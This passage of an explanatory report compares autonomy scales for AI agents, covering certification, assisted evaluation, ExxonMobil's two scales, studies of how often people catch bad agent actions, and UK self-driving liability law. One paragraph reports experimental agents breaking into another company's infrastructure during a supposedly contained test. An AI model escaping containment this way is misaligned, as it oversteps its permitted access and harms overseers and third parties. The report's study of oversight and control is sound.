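The independent body then runs its own tests against the objectives in the autonomy case. If the agent passes, the developer receives a certificate and stores it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. If the agent fails, the developer must revise the agent, the case or both. To certify the research agent at Feng L3, for example, a developer would need evidence that it reliably consults the user at the promised points, even when it could have chosen good sources alone.

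Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help people who combine agents from several developers. A group of only Feng L1 agents would get nothing done, because every agent would be waiting for instructions. A group of only Feng L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit it. Certificates could also help safety testers decide what to focus on, which might be long-term planning at Feng L4 and L5, and how the agent decides when to ask for help at Feng L2 and L3.

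A certificate lapses when the agent it covers changes. If the developer gives the agent a new tool that can alter a database, for example, the agent may face decisions that the original tests did not cover. The developer must then submit the updated agent and an updated autonomy case, although the independent body could review a minor change more quickly. Developers who often change an agent's model or prompts would therefore have to renew its certificate repeatedly.

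The certificate also depends on the developer to apply for renewal, whereas some later proposals make demotion automatic. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for tracking the evidence behind coding agents' work, an agent loses a level when a monitored measure crosses a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies a similar rule to each of an agent's skills separately. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but the software automatically lowers the level if quality falls. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for certification at each higher level.

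Users still have a part in choosing the autonomy level under all of these arrangements. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey in which software developers rated how independently they let coding agents work on 11 activities. They gave high autonomy most often for testing (53%) and least often for planning (34%). Differences between developers explained much more of the variation than differences between activities, but the two together left about 70% unexplained.

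Users can also stop using the control a designer gives them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of the company's coding agent automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. A certificate could accurately say that an agent asks for approval and still mislead a buyer about how much users check. The independent body would have to decide whether an "approve everything" button raises the agent's level, which Feng and colleagues do not settle.

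### What assisted evaluation measures

Most tests of AI agents are benchmarks, sets of tasks that an agent tries to complete alone. A high score does not show whether the agent would normally have asked for permission. Feng and colleagues therefore propose "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help and keeps a record of the help given. The user can again be a person or another AI agent. The test proceeds as follows:

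1. The tester chooses a success threshold and runs the agent without help. If the agent reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is at Feng L5.
2. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who approves or rejects its proposals, as at Feng L4. Later rounds add advice, as at Feng L3, and then closer involvement, until the agent reaches the threshold.
3. The tester examines the record of help and matches it to the descriptions of the five levels.

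Placing an agent at Feng L1 takes five rounds. To save time, the tester can start at the level that seems most likely and then try more or less help depending on the result.

However, this procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, so the agent's level can change without any new design decision by the developer. Suppose the research agent produces an acceptable report 70% of the time alone, 85% with approvals, and 95% with both approvals and advice. It is at Feng L5 if the threshold is 60%, Feng L4 if it is 80%, and Feng L3 if it is 90%. If a better model raises its success rate without help to 92%, it reaches Feng L5 at all three thresholds, even if it still asks the user the same questions in normal use.

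That result looks like a measure of capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate from autonomy. They first say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure measures the minimum it *needs*. These can differ, because a cautious agent may request far more help than it needs and an overconfident one may never request the help it needs.

The record of help partly fixes the method. Suppose an agent cannot act until someone approves each step. It fails the first round because nobody answers its requests, and it passes the second because the user approves every one. The rounds alone would put it at Feng L4. The record would show an approval before every action, which fits Feng L1 better, but Feng and colleagues do not explain which result should prevail when the two conflict.

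Assisted evaluation may be more useful for setting a ceiling. If a task requires 90% and the agent needs advice to reach it, the developer has a good reason not to release the agent at Feng L4. But an autonomy case has to prove that the agent doesn't exceed its stated level, so testers would have to give it tasks it can complete alone and check that it still stops to ask.

Other researchers have chosen one side of this distinction or measured both. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats autonomy as a "capability boundary", the most complex kind of task an agent completes often enough without help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) instead counts how often an agent has to ask a person to approve an action that its security policy does not clearly allow. Its main measure, TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks the agent completes with at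 most *k* such requests per task.

Suppose an invoice agent completes 60% of its tasks without asking (TCR@0), 80% with at most one approval per task (TCR@1), and 90% with no limit on approvals. The agent can then do 90% of the tasks, but 30% depend on approvals under the company's current policy. If the company starts holding every payment to a new supplier for approval, TCR@0 may fall while TCR with no limit stays at 90%. TCR therefore separates capability from permission more cleanly than assisted evaluation does, but it measures only the need for approvals and can't show whether an agent also needs a collaborator or a consultant.

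### ExxonMobil's two scales

Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate scales for capability and permission. They developed the scales for a review process, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers, that ExxonMobil had already used for two years. They credit Feng and colleagues with describing human roles clearly, but find that the Feng scale has no method for assessing an agent's capabilities or weighing the consequences of assigning it a level.

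The capability scale runs from C1 to C5. A C1 system recognises patterns, like software that labels objects in a camera image, and a C2 system reasons well enough to advise people. A C3 agent can plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined, such as analysing a particular dataset. A C4 agent can start from a broader goal, such as producing a market report, and work out the steps itself. A C5 agent could run an entire operation for long periods, monitoring itself and adapting. Zheng and colleagues compare C3 to a junior operator, C4 to a senior operator and C5 to a plant manager.

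The second scale, from A1 to A5, sets out what the organisation allows. It also describes what a failure at each level means for accountability:

| ExxonMobil level and human role | What the agent may do | Accountability implication |
|---|---|---|
| A1: "hands on" | Carry out one limited task when a person calls on it | The error is confined to that task, and the same person corrects it |
| A2: "instructions on" | Give advice; people carry out every action | Bad advice can lead people to make worse decisions |
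| A3: "eyes on" | Carry out a workflow under supervision; actions need approval, a way to reverse them or another safeguard | The agent's own actions can do harm, which supervision and reversal limit |
| A4: "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, including through irreversible actions that nobody approves individually | Failures come mainly from the design or the specification, since nobody supervises the steps |
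| A5: "mind off" | Make and carry out decisions within policies set in advance | Failures reveal gaps in governance, and the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable |

To combine the scales, reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may allow (A1 for C1, A2 for C2, and so on up to A5 for C5). They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the application before deploying it.

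Zheng and colleagues' principle for the second step is that an organisation should not allow an agent more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. The accountability column helps investigators look for the source of a failure, but it rarely identifies an accountable person. At A4, for example, a bad specification might come from the manager who set the goal, the engineer who encoded the limits or the reviewer who accepted both. ExxonMobil would need to record those roles separately.

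The order of the lowest levels is also odd, because an A1 agent can carry out a small task while an A2 agent can only give advice. The order makes sense only if the scale measures influence, since advice on an important decision can do more damage than an error in a small task. The CSA scale puts an agent that only gives advice at L0.

The capability ceiling creates a sharper disagreement with Feng and colleagues. They accept that an agent with modest abilities can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, and give the example of one that performs calculations in the background all day without supervision. On ExxonMobil's scales, a system that can do only this would probably be C1 and could go no higher than A1, where it acts only when a person calls on it. The ceiling is sensible for an agent that must handle unexpected situations, but too strict for reliable software that never meets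 them.

### A capable agent held at A3

ExxonMobil applied the two scales to a system that finds and repairs gaps in its data. The gaps occur when some of the live readings from drilling sensors never arrive. When an employee asks the system to "find and fix data gaps", a supervisor agent passes the request to a specialised agent that locates the gap, then to another that reads the job logs to find the cause. The system then starts a backfill job, which reruns part of the data processing to supply the missing data.

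Each specialised agent is C3 on its own, but Zheng and colleagues rate the complete system C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates several agents. Assessing only the individual agents would have missed this. The system falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt, and because its developers limit each specialised agent to short chains of reasoning, typically three or four steps.

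A C4 system could operate at A4, but ExxonMobil limits this one to A3. An unsupervised backfill job could corrupt other systems that use the data, reduce the data's quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. A person therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can intervene or reverse them. Zheng and colleagues add that the company is not prepared to let an agent work unsupervised on a platform this important, however capable it is technically.

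They also explain why the system does not have to stay at A2. People can check its output against independent data, its reasoning is short enough to follow, and they can reverse its repairs. But people can reverse a mistake only if they notice it, and one of the dangers is damage that nobody notices, so the supervision at A3 matters even for actions that staff can technically undo.

ExxonMobil built several controls to keep the system at A3. Software limits the number of times an agent can repeat a step, and the system keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter. It also passes the user's identity through the supervisor agent to each tool, so that a backfill job can be traced to the person whose request led to it, which a shared login would prevent.

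Zheng and colleagues describe A2 as a workable alternative for the same system. The system would find the gaps and recommend repairs, and employees would run the jobs. ExxonMobil could start at A2, move to A3 as its methods for reversing mistakes improved, and return to A2 if conditions changed. The capability rating would remain C4 throughout.

A second system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who must review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It is C3, but ExxonMobil keeps it at A2, where it only advises. Engineers often need their own judgement to tell whether its conclusions are right, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Both systems operate one level below their ceilings. Zheng and colleagues say that an organisation may use the full ceiling when it understands and manages the risks.

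These cases show that a company can apply the scales to working systems. They are weaker evidence that the scales make those systems safer, because Zheng and colleagues are ExxonMobil staff and report no error rates, no count of human interventions and no comparison with a looser setting. Zheng and colleagues designed the levels so that different reviewers would reach consistent conclusions, but they leave a study of how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work.

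Safin and Balta, of the German research institute fortiss, distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, meaning what it can see and affect, and argue that organisations have to choose the two together. When people supervise an agent less, they catch fewer of its mistakes, so it should have fewer ways to cause harm. By this reasoning, the data system might run unattended if it could only read data and report gaps, but it needs supervision if it starts backfill jobs.

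They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A supervisor's approval does not make a damaging backfill job easier to undo. ExxonMobil could let the system write its repairs to a temporary copy of the data, which staff would check before release. Safin and Balta call this "write staging", and it could justify more autonomy without changing the model.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

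Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building agents at the top of the scale. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that risks to people increase as users cede control. They examine values including safety, privacy, security, efficiency and fairness at different levels of autonomy, and find that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy. The results for some other values are mixed. For example, an accurate agent could save more time as it takes on more tasks, while an inaccurate one could multiply its errors.

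Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can create and run new code, which differs from Feng L5. At the four lower levels of their scale, developers control the code an agent can use and can block certain actions in advance, such as communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a way to act that its developers never considered, or combine individually harmless steps into something dangerous.

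The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. Feng and colleagues' research agent would count as fully autonomous under the code test if it ran its own analysis code at Feng L4, even though a user approved consequential actions. An unsupervised agent with only a calculator could be at Feng L5 without meeting the code test. A proposal to ban fully autonomous agents has to specify which of these two agents it covers.

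Mitchell and colleagues use a nuclear false alarm to show why people need to be able to refuse. By their account, computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America in 1980, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong argument for human approval before an irreversible action, but a weaker one against autonomy in general. It also depends on people having other information to check. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice could not catch a mistake this way.

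Mitchell and colleagues also consider the case for full autonomy. Supporters say it could help scientists understand human intelligence, compensate for human errors or, as part of artificial general intelligence, help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. Mitchell later described her position as more a way to redirect attention than a prohibition. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she said that innovation was most needed in guardrails, security and the handling of privacy breaches.

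Feng and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the risks of Feng L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, partly because small errors can build up when nobody corrects them. They allow two exceptions. One is when the information is too complex for the user to understand, so that intervening might make the result worse. The other is a closed environment, such as a simulation, that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world, where careful development might be justified.

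The first exception shows that a confused user should not edit the agent's work, but it is only partly persuasive because a Feng L5 agent still relies on that user to read its log and decide when to press the off switch. Someone who can't understand the information may not recognise when to stop the agent. A developer would need another safeguard, such as an independent check on the result before anyone uses it.

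The closed environment answers more of the objection because it removes the outside harm that Mitchell and colleagues fear. An experiment in a sealed simulation is also consistent with the narrower position in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which opposes deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings at the present stage of development.

The exception therefore applies only if the environment is really closed. According to Democracy Now!, OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that some of its experimental agents had hacked into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during what was supposed to be a controlled test. The incident doesn't disprove the exception, because Feng and colleagues require an environment that actually contains the consequences, but it does show that calling something a test isn't enough to establish containment. The developer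 needs evidence that the barriers hold against an agent actively looking for a way through them, and must renew that evidence whenever a more capable model is placed inside.

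## Rating real agents

An autonomy level is useful to a buyer, an insurer or a regulator only if someone besides the developer can check it. SAE International lets the manufacturer declare a driving feature's level, and some schemes for agents are no stricter. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for example, the assessor selects an agent's Feng level from a list, and that untested choice affects the agent's risk rating. Researchers have looked for better evidence in product documentation, source code and records of how people use agents.

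### Levels from public documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Kevin Feng, a co-author, also led the work on the Feng scale.

The sample came from 95 candidates and includes only general-purpose products that people can use without programming skills. Each product also had to attract wide public interest or come from a prominent developer, and it had to be capable of at least Feng L2. These criteria exclude the simplest assistants, specialised agents such as those for legal work, and agents that companies build only for themselves, so the sample can't show how much autonomy agents have in general.

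Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields about each agent, using documentation, websites, published papers and demonstrations. They divided the work by field, so the same specialists judged autonomy for every agent, and another author checked each entry. They did not test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Feng levels came out as follows:

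| Type of product | Agents | Usual Feng levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | ChatGPT Agent: L2 to L4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | Perplexity Comet: L4 to L5 |
| Business workflow platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 while a customer builds an agent; L3 to L5 once it runs | HubSpot Breeze: L1 to L3 during building; L5 when an event starts it automatically |

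Most of the ratings are ranges because a product's level depends on the feature in use, as a car's does. An ordinary chat is at Feng L1, while a "deep research" request in the same application can be at L3 to L5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranges from L1 to L4. It is much like a chatbot in its planning mode, but it carries out a series of steps alone when automatic approval is switched on. Staufer and colleagues point out that users of such a product may not realise when a request will lead to actions in the outside world.

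Each business platform's rating is for the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. HubSpot Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Breeze's L5 rating therefore describes a setting that customers can choose, which may not be the one most of them use. The ratings also use a simplified scale in which L5 leaves the user no means of involvement, whereas the observer at Feng L5 can still shut the agent down.

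The Index gives more detail about particular controls. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Comet and ChatGPT Agent can both act on websites for a user, but Comet lacks ChatGPT Agent's approval gates for sensitive operations. Five of the 30 agents offer a "watch mode" that lets users follow critical actions live.

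Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether a customer can monitor an individual run. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n have none, although they act on their own. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

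A company may have a stop button that it never describes in public, so a missing document doesn't prove that a control is missing. An on-screen trace may show what the agent did without showing who authorised it, and it may disappear when the user closes the window, so it isn't enough for traceability. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify that a request came from that agent.

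### Levels from source code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rated agents by reading their code without running it. This costs less than a live test, such as the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, and a dangerous agent can't do any harm because it never runs. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework that connects language models to tools and to one another. They picked the five most popular of these applications and five others for their significance.

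Three researchers scored each application on five attributes. Two concern impact, meaning what the agent can affect, and three concern oversight. The last column gives the number of applications with lower, middle and higher autonomy on each attribute:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Specific tools set up in advance | Runs any code | 0, 2, 8 |
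| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the computer it runs on | Access to the internet and that computer | 1, 2, 7 |
| Oversight: order of work | Fixed in advance | Flexible, but with a set limit | No set limit | 2, 5, 3 |
| Oversight: human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
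| Oversight: visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings in the code. AutoGen, for instance, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". An application gets a high autonomy score for human involvement if it uses "never", and for order of work if it sets no limit on the number of exchanges between agents.

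The separate scores show differences that a single level would hide. GPT-Academic, one of the ten, always consults the user, so it has the lowest autonomy score on human involvement. But it can run any code, has open access to its environment, and has no set limit on its work, so it has the highest score on three other attributes. Its overall level would depend on how much weight an assessor gave human involvement.

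The three researchers agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.67 for order of work and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software. Visibility was hard because a log that helps a developer find faults may mean nothing to the user.

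Scoring human involvement also raises problems that the agreement figure does not show. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one agent that consults a person while the others work without one. Their scoring rules give such mixed settings a middle score, yet Dream Team has the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. Even the "always" setting does not guarantee that an agent waits for approval, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets it continue if nobody answers.

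Code can't show how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation, how its actions will change its surroundings, or how well its users understand what they approve. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. The answer depends on which actions come before the approval, which a setting of "always" or "never" doesn't specify.

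Code inspection is better at finding what developers left unchanged. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, including those for human oversight. Composio, an exception, consistently overrode the default that isolates code from the computer it runs on. An inspector could flag that choice before anyone ran the application.

### One agent on several scales

Suppose an inspector has reliable evidence that the company has set up the invoice agent to carry out each entry, email and payment only after a clerk approves that action. The agent's level still depends on which scale the inspector uses.

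Gartner, a research and advisory company, published a scale with four levels in May 2026. As IT-Online reports, Level 1 agents only read data and show the results to the person who asked. Level 2 agents also recommend actions, which people carry out. Level 3 agents carry out actions only after a person approves each one, and Level 4 agents act alone within limits while people review exceptions and logs. Gartner recommends approval procedures with audit trails at Level 3. At Level 4 it adds continuous monitoring, fast ways to reverse actions, and automatic cut-offs when the agent crosses a threshold.

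The security practitioner Zeltser, who grades each kind of action separately, has a different numbering again. So does a 2021 scale by Simmler and Frischknecht, which Cihon and colleagues include in a comparison of autonomy levels. The invoice agent's place on each scale is:

| Scale | Level of the invoice agent | What the scale grades |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | L1 | What a person approves |
| Feng | L1 | The user's role |
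| Zeltser | L2 | Each kind of action, here all with approval |
| Simmler and Frischknecht | 2 | The person's part in a decision |
| Gartner | Level 3 | Access to systems and freedom to act |
| ExxonMobil | Plausibly A3 | The authority an organisation grants |

Some of the differences arise only because the scales number their levels differently. Reavis puts every agent that takes no actions at CSA L0, so agents that act start at L1. Gartner uses two levels for agents that can't change anything, so agents that act start at Level 3. CSA L1 therefore seems to be near the bottom of its scale and Gartner Level 3 near the top, although a person must approve every action at both levels.

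The ExxonMobil level reflects a more substantial difference. At A2 an agent only advises, while at A3 it carries out a workflow under safeguards such as approval. The invoice agent fits A3 because it makes the entries and payments itself. It is only "plausibly" A3 because a reviewer might choose A1 if the clerk used the agent for one small task at a time.

A rule that cites a level without naming the scale could therefore exempt agents that have less supervision than the ones it covers. Suppose a regulator requires an outside audit for every agent "at Level 3 or above". A company using Gartner's scale would need an audit for the invoice agent, even though a clerk approves each payment. Another company could use the CSA scale for an agent that pays invoices in approved batches of 50. That agent has less supervision but would be exempt, because it is at CSA L2. If companies may choose the scale,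 they have a reason to choose one that gives their agents lower levels.

The regulator could name a scale and its edition, but a description of what the agent can do would be clearer. A rule might cover "any agent that can make a payment without a person's approval of that payment". It would also have to specify whether it applies to the agent's current settings or to any setting the customer can select, because otherwise it would cover an agent like Claude Code in one mode but not in another.

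A low autonomy level shouldn't automatically mean light duties either. ARC scores agents from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, and an agent that needs approval for every action gets 1 for autonomy. But a 3 on any dimension puts an agent in the highest risk tier. The invoice agent could get a 3 for its authority to carry out complete transactions, and would then need the strictest controls even with the clerk in place.

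### How often people catch a bad action

All of these ratings assume that the person approving an action has actually reviewed it. Gartner warns that approvals can become less effective under time pressure or approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation more than they should, which is called automation bias. Several studies from 2026 measure how well people review what agents propose.

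The largest is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

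This pattern suggests fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The automated check that Anthropic now uses in place of most approval requests blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that check, so an independent replication would be useful, but the gap between the check and the testers is large. In the invoice example, a clerk who approves one action a minute would approve more than 50 requests in the first hour.

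People did better in a smaller experiment outside software development. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

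Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or reject every action, and they spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones, so they were paying some attention. Some approvals of unnecessary actions were reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate for unnecessary actions falls to 32%.

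Fatigue is a less likely explanation here because there were only 18 requests. The participants may have found the proposals helpful, even though nobody had asked for them. Fewer requests did not obviously improve judgement. In a second group of 44 participants, software approved eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven unnecessary ones. They approved 46% of the unnecessary actions.

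A third group of 35 people set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, which resembles setting a separate autonomy level for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. The study wasn't designed to explain this higher rate, and Yan ran it alone with a simulated assistant and no real consequences. It still suggests that people who set their own limits won't necessarily enforce them.

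Records of everyday work suggest the same. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who review code changes proposed by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% became more likely to approve. The study attributes this more to habit than to well-founded trust, because reviewers also put less effort into their comments. Better code could also explain some of this pattern, since it gives reviewers less to comment on.

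In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any code. Because all the reports describe failures, they can't show how often approval works.

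### Whether monitoring can replace approval

An agent nominally at CSA L1 may in practice have much more freedom if people approve almost everything. But switching off approval requests is different from answering them without reading them.

Switching off permission requests changes the level because it removes the approval gate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An assessor who read only the default settings would have put those sessions at CSA L1, even though nobody was approving individual actions.

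When someone clicks "approve" without reading, the agent still has to wait for approval, so its permitted autonomy hasn't changed. The log would show that a named person approved each action, but not whether that person understood it. To check this, a company could insert a few harmless imitations of bad requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, and count how many its staff reject.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets experienced users' behaviour more favourably. It compared Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had completed. Those with around 750 sessions approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes,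 asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. By this argument, a user who approves fewer actions may supervise the agent just as well, and a rule requiring approval of every action would add work without necessarily making anyone safer.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they appear. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions therefore have little to do with preventing harm. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more help. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published it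 in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other people from the start.

*Let the Agent Do It?* adds the objection that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. The two accounts could both be true, since some people may monitor carefully while others have stopped looking. Anthropic's figures on interruptions can't separate the two groups because they don't show how many mistakes users missed.

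Monitoring also works better for some tasks than for others. Developers can test code and compare versions before releasing it, which gives them time to find an agent's mistakes. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Long turns are also harder to monitor. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

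Anthropic also analysed almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. An AI model classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. If that is roughly right, a company could require approval only for actions it can't undo and monitor the rest, so people would have far fewer requests to read. This would help much less with the invoice agent, because payments and emails make up 220 of its 420 daily actions, and the company can reliably stop them only before they go out.

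## Liability in automated driving, and a proposal to extend it to agents

If an agent makes a wrong payment, someone may be held responsible for the harm, whether a clerk approved the payment without reading it or nobody approved it at all. Lawmakers have spent longer on a similar question about automated cars, where a person who stops watching can kill someone.

The simplest rule would assign liability by SAE level, to the human at the low levels, where the driver must watch the road, and to the company behind the system at the high ones. British law resembles this rule but does not use the levels, and the outcomes of two fatal crashes in the United States fit the rule badly.

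### One legal threshold

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be designed or adapted so that one of its features lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

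In this test, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The minister must publish principles for judging safety that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted.

A vehicle can pass the test on a motorway and fail it in a city centre. Each authorisation therefore lists the places and circumstances in which a feature may drive, similar to SAE International's operational design domain. It also specifies how to switch the feature on and off, and whether someone must be in a position to take the controls.

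The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend changes to the law, proposed such a scheme in a joint 2022 report. They used SAE International's definitions to explain the technology but wrote that their tests were "not tied to a particular SAE level". Likewise, the Act's rules on authorisation and users' liability do not mention SAE levels.

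The Law Commissions made this choice because no test can conclusively verify an SAE level, and a law that relieves drivers of responsibility needs a standard that an authority can check in advance. They had also found that people understood the levels differently, even people who worked in the field. A common mistake was to think that only a Level 5 vehicle can complete a trip without human help, although a Level 4 vehicle can do so if the whole trip is within its operational design domain.

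SAE Level 3 shows how the two approaches differ. A Level 3 feature could pass the self-driving test if it drives safely without anyone monitoring it, and if its request for the person to take over is clear and early enough. It would fail if its safety depended on the person noticing danger without an alert. The SAE level alone therefore does not settle who is responsible. The law has three positions, which correspond only roughly to the levels:

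| Legal position | What the person does | Who is responsible for the driving | Roughly comparable SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorised self-driving feature in use | Drives, or watches the system and corrects it | The driver | 0 to 2, and any higher-level feature without authorisation |
| User-in-charge feature in use | Sits where they can take control | The authorised company, which answers to the regulator | 3 and some of 4 |
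| No-user-in-charge feature in use | Travels as a passenger, or is not there at all | The authorised company, with a licensed operator to deal with problems on the journey | 4 and 5 |

### What the person in the driving seat still answers for

The "user-in-charge" is someone who could take the controls while a self-driving feature is on, but is not using them. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light, for example, the user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence, although someone driving the car themselves would be.

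This immunity covers only the driving. For other purposes the user-in-charge still counts as the driver, and must insure the car, report accidents and make sure children wear seat belts. They are also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for illegal parking if they walk away from the car. Anyone who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised locations loses the immunity.

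Although the user-in-charge is not responsible for how an authorised car drives, switching the feature on can itself be a crime. The user commits an offence if a competent and careful user would have seen, at that moment, that the vehicle's condition made automated driving dangerous. Bald tyres might be an example. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle's condition causes a death.

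The immunity can also run out during a journey. A car may issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The Act requires the minister to make rules ensuring that any lawful user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare for driving and take over. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, then give a second alert and deal safely with a user who still hasn't responded.

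If the user ignores the demand, they become responsible for what happens after the period ends. But they keep their immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed demand. This might apply if the car stopped dead in the fast lane because its user had fallen asleep.

### The companies and the insurer

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the manufacturer, a software company or a joint venture between them. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the self-driving test, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. A public register records its name, so an injured person or a regulator does not have to work out which of several suppliers to approach.

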